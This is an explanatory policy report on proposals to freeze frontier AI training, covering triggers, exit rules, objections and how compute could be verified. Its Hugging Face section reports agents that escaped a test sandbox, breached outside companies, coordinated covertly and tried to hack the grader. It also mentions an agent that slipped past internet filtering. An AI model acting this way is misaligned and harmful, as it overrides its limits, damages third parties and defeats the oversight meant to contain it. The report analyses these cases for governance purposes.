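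On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), their reason is that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. To pass the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what a model is doing.

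OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. The model reads a passage in small pieces, called tokens, and estimates how likely each possible next token is. If it gives the N tokens that actually appear probabilities of p₁, p₂, …, p_N, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N). A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8.

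Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that companies calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Even splitting the text differently changes the result. Suppose two models each give the same passage an overall probability of one in a million. If one splits the passage into ten tokens and the other into five, their perplexities are 4.0 and 15.8, although both predicted the passage equally well. An inspector could correct for this by scoring per character on a secret set of texts. But how well a model predicts text is only indirectly related to what it can do as an agent with tools, and agents are what alarmed people in 2026.

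| | Amodei, September | Amodei, 30 November | OpenAI, 30 November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What to limit | The rate of unchecked AI progress | The use of new models to build their successors, and models whose capabilities outrun their safeguards | How far superintelligence exceeds people |
| How to measure it | Embedded evaluators inside each company | Capability tests and a waiting period | Perplexity and other evaluations |
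| Who enforces it | Companies together, with government support | Federal law and a qualified agency | Shared industry standards, with no explained role for government |
| What stays open | Training continues, more slowly | Training continues unless the agency blocks it | Training continues up to each threshold |

Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that he would like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties. Amodei gives three reasons against a pause: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build AI safely. Reliable verification would address only the first. If the other two are enough for him, he would oppose even a freeze that every government could enforce.

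Some legislators want to go further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar answered the November essay by promoting a bill he wrote with Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI.

### Tests and self-improvement as triggers

A prepared freeze needs a trigger, an event or measurement that would lead governments to use it. The most orderly trigger would be a test result showing that a model has a dangerous capability. Amodei wants government agencies or licensed outsiders to test for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security, with the power to block a release, a training run or internal use. For a global freeze, the United States would also have to share a result it might prefer to keep secret, for example that an American model can hack into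 power stations, and China would have to believe it.

Tests can also come too late, because they can't begin until a model exists, and by then the developer may be using it internally and thieves may want its weights. Amodei would therefore require a risk assessment each time a company starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally. Mowshowitz supports this but worries that a company could write a report that satisfied the law without revealing much, and he sees nothing yet that would give the tests "teeth".

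Recursive self-improvement is the trigger closest to the July signatories' concerns, but it is hard to measure. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's systems, and that engineers shipped about eight times as much code per quarter as they had a few years earlier. These figures measure coding output, but they do not show how much sooner the next model will arrive. Claude's share of the code could reach 99 percent while people still chose every experiment.

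Inspectors would learn more from the rate of progress itself. By Scher and colleagues' figure, better training methods cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year, so it halves about every 7.6 months. Governments could agree to stop if the halving time fell below, say, three months. But inspectors would need data from inside the companies, and the fast progress would continue during the several months they would need to distinguish a lasting change from one good idea.

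Choosing the threshold is no easier, because self-improvement is developing gradually and there is no obvious day on which to stop. Amodei separates AI that assists researchers from full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human involvement. If full self-improvement were the trigger, the freeze would begin only after people had left the process. A trigger set at the start of the process has arguably been met already, since Amodei wrote in September that it was starting across the industry, citing Anthropic's own work and an essay from OpenAI, Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026). In June, Anthropic had said "We are not there yet" and warned, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), that self-improvement could arrive within two years.

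### The Hugging Face attack and the pauses that followed

Loss of control over AI agents is the only trigger that had a realistic trial in 2026. In July, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model with reduced refusals on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which agents try to exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's account, as summarised by The Decoder, the agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in a cache proxy (a server that passes on and stores requests), gained higher privileges and reached a machine with internet access. They then concluded that Hugging Face might host solutions to the test, and attacked it. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they also broke into at least one other company, Modal Labs.

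METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, although OpenAI believed it had isolated them from one another. About 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

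The attack took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report. Anthropic was slower in a less serious case. It disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured evaluations, in incidents going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. A trigger that depends on companies noticing and reporting such events could therefore start a freeze weeks or months late.

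The attack also arose during a dangerous-capability test. Governments that use such tests to trigger a freeze would need to contain the models better than OpenAI did. They would also have trouble trusting the scores if agents tried to hack the grader, as Amodei says these did.

Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If he is right and governments had treated the July attack as their trigger, W would have been 6 to 12 months from September. Scher and colleagues would allow 120 days to gather chips into declared facilities. Without earlier preparation, that would have left roughly two to eight months for every other step, including negotiations between the United States and China.

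The incident led to a series of pauses by individual companies. Altman told Axios that the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* and reports by the Associated Press describe the pauses before November.

| Company and time | What it stopped | For how long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for deployment | Two weeks |
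| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks for the higher-risk environments |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, evaluation and tool-using inference with its most capable models | Until it was confident in additional safeguards |
| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks |

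These pauses are good evidence that a company can stop quickly, even with billions of dollars at stake, but weaker evidence that a coordinated freeze could work. Each company chose what to stop and judged for itself when to resume. OpenAI later complained that it makes such decisions without knowing whether its competitors follow comparable standards, and said the September pause had a "real competitive cost".

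Reports also disagreed about what set off the September pause. The Press Trust of India traced it to an agent that got past internet filtering on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press connected it with agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. If governments had promised to stop whenever a particular event occurred, they could not leave the cause vague as a company can.

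In September OpenAI also stopped inference with tools, because agents can do damage without further training. A freeze on training alone would have left those agents running. Anthropic's November delay looks more like a freeze, since it held back a new frontier model, but no incident triggered it. Anthropic used the time to strengthen its safeguards and moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to alignment, security and monitoring. This at least partly answers Amodei's question about what anyone would do with extra time.

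Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) reports that Altman expected companies like his to slow their releases so that controls could catch up. If they do, pauses of a few weeks may become routine, and governments would find it harder to recognise an incident that calls for a larger pause.

### A catastrophe, or a willing rival

Most of the triggers so far depend on experts interpreting evidence, but everyone would notice a public catastrophe. Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London, argues that a crisis could open the way to an international agreement. If this is right, the preparations matter even more, because governments in a crisis will use whatever plan already exists. Sawyer gave much the same reason for signing the July statement.

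A catastrophe is also easier to define in law. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*, the bill would apply only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake, and would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model. The rule would be clear but slow if officials counted only harm that had already happened, whereas counting possible harm would let them act earlier but revive disputes over forecasts.

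Past damage may give little warning, because losses could go from negligible to enormous between one incident and the next. The July attack hurt nobody and cost little, but the stronger swarm Amodei describes might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, hundreds of times the bill's threshold. A catastrophe that disabled communications or government would also make a freeze harder to organise.

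The remaining trigger is a rival's readiness to stop as well. The Berkeley group's hardwired pause assumes this, and Amodei suggests a limited version as his third step, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He compares it to the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles and considers it barely possible. The comparison is apt in that the first SALT agreement, in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers on each side for five years while talks continued. But each country could count the other's launchers by satellite, and satellites cannot show what a chip is calculating.

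Governments could judge a rival's readiness for a freeze by what it permits. Admitting foreign inspectors to one large data centre would be better evidence than a speech, because the rival would have to give something up. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes a more modest step, the agreement between Washington and Beijing on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

This trigger does not depend on how dangerous AI has become, so it could come years too early or too late. It may also never come if each government waits for the other. Amodei's wider programme might delay it further. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) quotes him asking for "blocks on remote access to data centres by China", along with tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment. These measures would give the United States more time to develop AI slowly, but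 Chinese officials could reasonably see them as an attempt to win the AI race.

### From a trigger to a halt

The American government could act without waiting for a treaty. AI Futures Project has set out domestic options for a temporary pause, including a rule that companies use all their computing power to run inference for outside customers. Officials could apply it to a small number of companies already subject to American law. Companies would still earn revenue, which should make the rule easier for them to accept. But customers could still use the models for AI research, and tool-using agents of the kind that attacked Hugging Face would stay in service.

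A pause by the United States alone would also use up its lead. The project's Plan A deals with this by having the United States and China pause together. A domestic pause could be the first step toward a joint one. For example, Washington might halt large training runs for four months and extend the halt only if Beijing joined and accepted inspections. With a lead of 6 to 7 months, American developers would probably still be ahead if the offer failed. But the inspectors and inspection methods would have to be ready on the first day, because four months is too short to prepare them.

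A freeze prepared in advance also needs an exit condition, a stated test for relaxing or ending it. The proposals and pauses of 2026 include several kinds of exit condition. Amodei's waiting period expires after 60 to 90 days unless an agency extends it. OpenAI's thresholds rise when developers demonstrate adequate safeguards. Anthropic planned to review its delay in January and extend it if the company was not satisfied with progress on safety and security.

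A fixed end date is easy to verify, but it may pass before anyone has solved the problem, and companies could spend the wait preparing larger runs. A safety test addresses the problem directly, provided someone can define the test. OpenAI's emphasis on whether people can monitor a model is more concrete than most suggestions. But models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable, so a monitoring method that works on today's models might fail on the first one trained after the freeze. Governments could lower this risk by lifting the freeze in steps, allowing one somewhat larger run under inspection and testing the resulting model before permitting the next.

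The conditions for ending a freeze should also match the reason for starting it. If governments stopped training because agents had escaped from a test environment, better containment might be enough to justify restarting. It would do very little to justify restarting if they had stopped because AI systems were improving themselves faster than people could follow.

The voting rule matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose the United States and China both have a veto. If the freeze lapses unless both vote to renew it, either country can end it. If it continues until both vote to lift it, either can prolong it indefinitely, perhaps because it is behind and wants time to catch up in chips. A country that expected the other's veto to hurt it would have good reason not to join, so negotiators would have to agree on how a freeze ends before it could begin.

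## The case against a freeze

Some people would reject a freeze even if governments could agree on when it would begin and how it would end, and a few of them see no danger for it to prevent. Prakash Narayanan, a former investment banker who comments on AI, puts the chance that AI kills everyone by 2050 at "literally zero", according to Shapira's *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*. Narayanan expects recursive self-improvement within a year, but thinks no single AI can take control of the future because somebody has to pay for every data centre. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, is less absolute. He calls AI a human-built engineering system rather than an uncontrollable force, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. He would let evidence and market forces set its pace, but also wants companies to report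 incidents.

Other opponents accept that the danger is serious. Amodei prefers pacing, and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. OpenAI's leaders want limits that rise as safeguards improve. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* concedes "immense risks" but argues for a secure American lead and stronger defences, with American companies finding and fixing software flaws before attackers do. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) would accept a fairly high chance of catastrophe and pause only briefly, at a late stage.

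Better evidence of danger might persuade Narayanan or Gong, and reliable verification might persuade someone who mainly fears China. Neither would do much to persuade Bostrom, because his argument already allows for a large danger and perfect control over timing.

Some well-known critics of stopping don't oppose a global freeze. The blogger Scott Alexander objects to companies and countries stopping alone but supports a global pause, as Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Free Beacon's complaint that unilateral disarmament fails is also about stopping alone. It may be right, since in the model in *Agreements Have a Clock*, if the leader pauses alone, a follower overtakes it after about 12 months.

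### The cures that would come later

Amodei began as a biologist and moved into AI because he thought it would speed up medical research. A freeze would delay any cures that larger models might help find.

Bostrom takes this argument furthest. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left now and would have about 1,400 if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Suppose the only choice is between launching superintelligence now, with a probability x of killing everyone, and never launching it. Launching gives people a longer expected life if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which is true when x is below 97 percent. If the new medicine added only 20 years to the 40, x would have to be below 33 percent.

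Governments can also wait, so Bostrom's second model is more relevant to a freeze. The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and safety research reduces it at a rate r. Meanwhile people die at a rate m₀, which falls to m₁ after a successful launch. The wait that gives people alive today the longest expected life is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

and there is no reason to wait if the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less.

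Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5 percent a year, the constant death rate that gives an average of 40 years of remaining life. But 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8 percent of the world's population. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, uses 0.75 percent and suspects that Bostrom's rate is much too high. The table applies Bostrom's formula to both rates, assuming that research cuts the risk by a tenth each year.

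| Risk at the start | Best wait at 2.5 percent | Best wait at 0.75 percent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 percent | None | About 5 years |
| 20 percent | About 8 months | About 11 years |
| 50 percent | About 9 years | About 20 years |

Carlsmith's rate is better for a wait of a few years because it is close to the share of people who would die in that time. Over decades, the people alive today grow old and their death rate rises, so the longest waits in the last column are probably too long.

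Both columns leave out people not yet born. Carlsmith gives future generations a lot of weight and counts the chance that another disaster, such as an engineered pandemic, will strike during the delay. He estimates that waiting is worthwhile as long as each year lowers the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks this is easy to achieve for years, though maybe not for decades. On these figures, the medical objection is weak against a freeze of a few years and much stronger against one that lasts a generation.

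The objection also assumes that the cures depend on larger general-purpose models. Scher and colleagues would keep existing models in use and allow exceptions for medical technology, so their freeze would delay only part of what AI could do for medicine.

### The overhang argument

An overhang is a gap between the models developers have built and the models they could build with the chips and methods available. Critics argue that a freeze would create a large one, in five steps:

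1. Factories keep making AI chips during the freeze, because customers still want inference.
2. Researchers keep finding better training methods through small experiments.
3. The largest permitted model stays the same size, so the gap widens every month.
4. When the freeze ends, developers put all the new chips and methods to use at once, and each one hurries because its competitors can do the same.
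5. AI capabilities jump within months. Researchers never get to study the models in between, and society has no time to adapt to them.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* describes a scenario in which computing quadruples every year. If training efficiency also keeps improving threefold a year, developers' effective computing grows 12-fold a year, and after a three-year freeze it would be 12³, or 1,728, times as large. Without a freeze, developers might have reached the same point over those three years, releasing a series of models on the way. Bostrom mentions a more extreme case in which the freeze holds until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware, by which point nobody can govern them.

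The first step fails if governments limit chips as well as training. AI Impacts, a research group, concluded that other technologies do not show overhangs of this kind. One reader objected that progress in most technologies depends on research into the technology itself, whereas progress in AI may depend on computing, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause. This good objection makes the historical record less reassuring.

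Researchers disagree about the second step. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues past advances in AI methods and counts how many used less computing than various caps would allow. It finds that caps alone are unlikely to slow such advances dramatically, although caps set at a tenth to a hundredth of the computing used in 2025 frontier training might slow them somewhat. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes new methods come from computing spent on experiments. In its model, halving the growth of computing also halves the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete.

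That second paper does not fully answer the overhang argument, because a freeze on large training runs would still allow small experiments. Under either paper's assumptions, methods would keep improving unless governments also restricted experiments or the supply of chips.

A better reply, to the fourth step, is that developers do not have to use the accumulated computing to go faster. In the *Risk Ceilings* scenario, a lab normally uses half its computing for capability research. After a year's wait its computing has quadrupled, so it can follow the original research schedule with one eighth of it and put the rest into safety. Under one version of this policy, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. These figures are based on the AI Futures Project's judgments, because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

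Somebody would also have to hold every lab to the old schedule after the freeze, when the temptation to go faster would be greatest. The overhang argument is therefore strong against a freeze that ends all at once but fairly weak against one that governments lift in steps. Even a freeze meant to be lifted in steps would end all at once if the treaty collapsed.

### Safety research on models nobody has built

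Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers could test the system itself and use its abilities in their work. He would therefore move quickly to that point and then pause, probably for months or a few years. Amodei's proposed waiting period is likewise meant to give researchers time to examine a new model, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Under a freeze, researchers would have no newer model to study than the last one trained before it began.

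But researchers are a long way from understanding the models they already have. They could spend years studying why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and nobody would need to train a larger model for that. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone can locate the last safe moment, and their doubt applies to Bostrom's plan too. Xue Lan, who directs an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University, also warned at the Hong Kong forum where Gong spoke that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross its limits, according to Free Press Journal.

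The objection gets stronger as a freeze goes on, because researchers will probably learn less each year from the same models. Carlsmith adds that human alignment researchers are scarce and slow. He wants any restraint to let AI systems do safety research, with enough computing power to run them. Scher and colleagues are more wary of relying on AI for this, so supporters of a freeze disagree about how to use the time.

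Secret government programmes would make matters worse. A reader of Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, argued that outside researchers would be studying the last public models while governments built systems that resembled them less and less. This is speculation, but it shows why a badly enforced freeze could be worse for safety than no freeze.

### Who would control the enforcers

Bostrom fears that the apparatus for enforcing a worldwide freeze could push the world in a totalitarian direction. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI but none on aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch. Le Pogam was attacking a proposal for American law, but his complaint applies more strongly to a worldwide freeze, because citizens can vote out a national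 government but not an international inspectorate.

Carlsmith's main worry about restraint is also that it could concentrate power dangerously. He thinks a domestic regulator can stop a company without controlling any AI itself, much as aviation regulators certify aircraft without building them. No equally neutral body exists between countries. The enforcer might be the country with the strongest armed forces and the best AI, and it might keep developing AI while stopping everyone else.

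Carlsmith suggests safeguards such as independent oversight bodies, transparency rules and sunset clauses, which end a power on a set date unless governments renew it. Supporters of a freeze can reply that unrestrained development concentrates power too, since one company or government could gain a decisive advantage from superintelligence without anyone's consent.

How much surveillance a freeze needs depends on what it forbids. Inspectors can control large clusters of chips without watching ordinary people. Looking for secret research into better training methods would mean watching researchers, and Carlsmith finds the apparatus this would require much scarier than controls on chips. If governments leave research alone to avoid this, methods improve and the overhang grows. Scher and colleagues chose to restrict research, and the objection about power applies most strongly to this part of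 their plan.

Governments would be tempted to exempt their own armed forces. Bostrom warns that an exemption for national security would move AI work from civilian laboratories to military ones, with less public oversight and more emphasis on destructive uses. An international freeze without exemptions might avoid this, if the armed forces obeyed it.

### Would a country want to cheat?

Critics often treat the temptation to cheat as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does.

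Carlsmith doubts that AI has to be like this and gives an example with two countries. The chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if your rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. Rushing makes sense if your rival is rushing, since coming first is safer and more profitable. But if your rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate as long as it expects the other to.

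These numbers can be used to calculate how much a government must value sharing the future with its rival for holding back to be the better choice. If victory is worth 1 and extinction 0, rushing against a rival that holds back is worth 0.5, while holding back together is worth 0.9 times the value of the shared outcome. Holding back is therefore better if the government values the shared outcome at more than about 56 percent of victory. But a government that thought the risk was 2 percent if it rushed and 1 percent if it didn't would hold back only if it valued the shared outcome at about 99 percent of victory, so it would almost certainly cheat if it expected to get away with it.

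A government's temptation to cheat depends heavily on how dangerous it believes AI to be. Modest checks might be enough for a freeze between two governments that both fear AI, but they would need to be very good if one of the two were sceptical.

Commentators also disagree about whom a halt or slowdown would favour. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes Chinese experts as saying that both sides of the American debate want to contain China and preserve American dominance. *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) takes the opposite view. Both could be partly right, because trailing countries could catch up in models while export controls preserved the leader's advantage in chips. If the freeze did not cover chip factories, China could use the time to catch up in manufacturing. Negotiators could address this by including chip production,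 but that would make the treaty much more intrusive.

### A temporary measure that lasts

Bostrom fears a "permaban" partly because people may say "not today" each time a launch date arrives. He compares this to deciding to swim and then hesitating at the edge of the cold water. The people in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting, even if sick and elderly people would rather take the risk. With many competing developers, somebody would eventually go ahead, but a strict global freeze is meant to prevent that.

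In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) finds it hard to understand the fear that a freeze would never end. She compares it to being on fire and refusing to be put out in case you can never get warm again. She argues that people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe, and she thinks stopping too much would do far less harm than stopping too little.

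Grace is probably right that a permanent freeze is unlikely. It would have to survive changes of government and the constant temptation to cheat. Carlsmith doubts that even a freeze of several decades would hold, mainly because of hold-outs, defections and secret work on methods.

Carlsmith points out that restarting could still be difficult. To judge whether an American company's next model was safe, international inspectors might need to see its most valuable methods, and some of those inspectors would be Chinese. The United States could refuse to share those methods, and then nobody could approve the model. Carlsmith also warns against demanding something like a formal proof of safety, because the world stays exposed to other dangers while it waits. The 2025 superintelligence statement set scientific consensus as the standard, and reaching it could take a very long time.

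### What arms control suggests

Free Beacon uses the Non-Proliferation Treaty to argue that an AI treaty would fail. Five countries were recognised nuclear powers when the treaty began, and four more have acquired the bomb since. According to the article, most allies chose not to build their own because of American protection rather than the treaty, and many South Koreans now want nuclear weapons.

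The Non-Proliferation Treaty's record is better than this suggests. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and nine have them today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and Israel had probably built its first weapon before the treaty opened for signature in 1968. North Korea is the only country that joined and went on to acquire the bomb. The treaty's effect is hard to separate from that of American security guarantees, but an AI treaty could offer guarantees too, as the plan by Scher and colleagues does.

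The arms control agreements between Washington and Moscow are a closer match for a freeze between two rivals. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. Inspectors at chip factories would do a similar job. Such agreements can also break down. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it.

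Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, every country agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and they have eliminated almost all production. These chemicals were ordinary commercial products, used in refrigerators and spray cans. The protocol is therefore a counterexample to TechCentral.ie's *The great threat from artificial intelligence*, which names arms as the only technologies that come to mind as subject to direct intervention. It also partly answers the point in ChinaTechNews' *The Complex Landscape of AI Development* (2026) that AI differs from Cold War weapons because companies are racing as well as states, and for economic reasons.

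| | Nuclear weapons | Ozone-destroying chemicals | Frontier training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scarce input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Output of a few large producers | Advanced chips from a few companies |
| Does it get easier to cheat? | Slowly, since physics sets how much material a bomb needs | Slowly | Quickly, as better methods reduce the chips needed |
| Signs of cheating | Tests shake the ground | Scientists can measure the gases in the air | Large data centres are visible, but their calculations are not |
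| Copying the result | Each bomb needs more material | Each tonne needs more production | Anyone with the weights can copy a model almost for free |
| Substitute for those who give it up | An ally's protection | Other chemicals | Existing models, which do only part of the job |

The reliance on a scarce input is the closest parallel with earlier treaties and the main reason to think a freeze could work at all. The parallel is weaker when it comes to detecting cheating. When emissions of a banned ozone-destroying gas rose after 2012, scientists noticed it in air samples and traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. Training a model releases nothing comparable into the air. Carlsmith cites the Biological Weapons Convention as a warning, because it had no effective verification and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret programme despite the treaty.

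The other big difference is that the makers of ozone-destroying chemicals could switch to substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, came to support controls as substitutes became feasible, and it could go on selling to the same customers. AI companies could sell access to their existing models during a freeze, but their investors have paid for better ones.

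## Can training in cloud data centres be verified?

Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but they cannot see what the chips are calculating. If governments know where the chips are, they could probably rule out the very largest training runs. A limit as low as 10²⁴ FLOP would be much harder to verify, because a forbidden run would take only a small part of a large customer's computing. Undeclared data centres are a separate problem.

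Imagine a company called Larkfield that rents 20,000 H100 chips from a cloud provider for 60 days. Larkfield says it will run an existing model that summarises medical records for hospitals. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second per chip, the average assumed earlier for a training run, the chips could perform

20,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 5.18 million seconds = 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is 41 times the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. Larkfield could carry out a forbidden run with all its chips in 35 hours, or with fewer than 500 of them over the full 60 days. Either way, the run would use about 2.4 percent of the total chip time. If the limit were 5 × 10²⁶, Larkfield could not exceed it even by running every chip for the full 60 days. Inspectors would then only need to count the chips and the days.

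Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which the operator of a data centre shows that the chip-hours it cannot explain are too few for a violation. Larkfield's lease comes to 28.8 million chip-hours and a forbidden run needs about 700,000, so the provider would have to explain more than 97 percent of the lease. The table lists steps that could help.

| Step | What a rival could learn | Status |
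| --- | --- | --- |
| Register the chips | How much computing a country has, and where | Governments could start now |
| Identify the customer | Who rents large amounts of computing | Cloud providers already do some of this |
| Infer the work from power, traffic and similar signals | How busy the chips are, and possibly details of a model's design | Tests on single chips and servers; simulations of whole buildings |
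| Re-run samples of the work | The model and the customer's data, if the checking facility leaks | Proposal |
| Send inspectors and install cameras | The layout of the data centre, and the code if inspectors may read it | Ready to use |
| Record network traffic | Fingerprints of the data | Design only |
| Build limits into the hardware | Little, if the limits work without human inspection | Network limits are possible now; secure chips need years of work |
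| Switch off the chips | Almost nothing | Ready to use |

### Registering the chips and the customer

A register would list every AI chip by serial number, owner and location, and owners would report each sale or move. Inspectors could then visit Larkfield's provider and check that the chips are the ones it declared. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that governments could set up such a register within a year. Governments could use it to work out the maximum computing capacity of a data centre, but not what the chips are being used for.

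A chip could also help confirm its location. Servers in known places would send it signals and time its replies. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. But each chip signs its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could have another machine answer from the declared location. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* gives this kind of tracking a low rating for technical readiness and inspections a high one.

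Governments could practise verification while enforcing export controls on AI chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video inspections and live walkthroughs directed by an auditor as relatively established methods. American officials could use them to check that exported chips are where the buyer says they are, and later adapt them for a treaty.

Larkfield's provider would also have to establish who Larkfield is. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) draws on the rules banks follow. Providers would look for one organisation posing as several customers, and a government team could investigate shell companies that conceal the real owner. Officials could also ask whether a medical software company plausibly needs 20,000 chips. But a real company that serves hospitals could still train a forbidden model,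 so identification mostly helps inspectors decide whom to examine more closely.

*How to Catch a GPU* compares eight sets of treaty proposals and finds that seven include on-site inspectors but only two include customer identification. This is understandable, because a provider can report a dishonest customer, but a treaty also has to deal with a government that wants its own companies to cheat.

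### American rules on customers and remote access

According to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), an executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Larkfield's whole lease falls below that threshold.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department also proposed requiring cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Export controls mainly govern where companies ship chips, so foreign companies can still rent the same chips over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let officials restrict such rentals. On 30 November Amodei was still asking for blocks on Chinese remote access, so the rules in force by then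 apparently still allowed at least some of it.

Even if the 2024 proposal and the House bill were fully in force, the United States would be far from able to verify a freeze. Both measures cover foreign customers, but a freeze would also have to bind American customers and American providers that train their own models. Providers would report to the US government, and the Chinese government would have no way to check the reports. Inspectors would also need evidence of what the chips did, beyond the customer's name and declared purpose.

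### Inferring the work from signals

A cloud provider already knows how many chips a customer has rented, for how long, and how the chips are connected to each other. These facts can rule out a large training run but cannot prove one, since serving a popular model to its users may also take 20,000 chips for 60 days.

Network traffic and power use are more informative. During training, each chip typically works on part of the data, and the chips then exchange corrections to the model's weights. Their power use rises while they calculate and falls while they communicate, in a cycle that lasts about a second. Inference needs much less traffic between distant chips, and its power use varies less regularly.

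Rahman and Tajdari tested whether the sensors built into Nvidia chips can distinguish training from other work. They recorded power, temperature, memory use and similar readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Their program recognised training with 98.2 percent accuracy overall, but only 43 to 87 percent on the hardest kinds of disguised work it had not seen before. It also mistook other work for training about 3 percent of the time. At that rate it would flag some 600 of Larkfield's chips even if Larkfield were honest, although inspectors could reduce false alarms by looking at groups of chips together.

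This method suits a cloud provider checking on a customer, because the customer controls its own software but not the provider's machines. A rival government checking on the provider would find it much less convincing, because the provider could falsify the readings. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that the chips would then need tamper-resistant sensors.

The rival could bring its own sensor instead. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of an H200 chip, a successor to the H100. Their program distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not seen. The clearest sign of training came when the chip updated the model's weights. The methods they tested for disguising training slowed it by 28 to 69 percent.

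Inspectors would need physical access to attach such probes, and the probes might reveal too much. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks in which researchers used physical signals to recover a model's design and even its weights. An American company would have good reason to worry about a Chinese-owned probe in its data centre.

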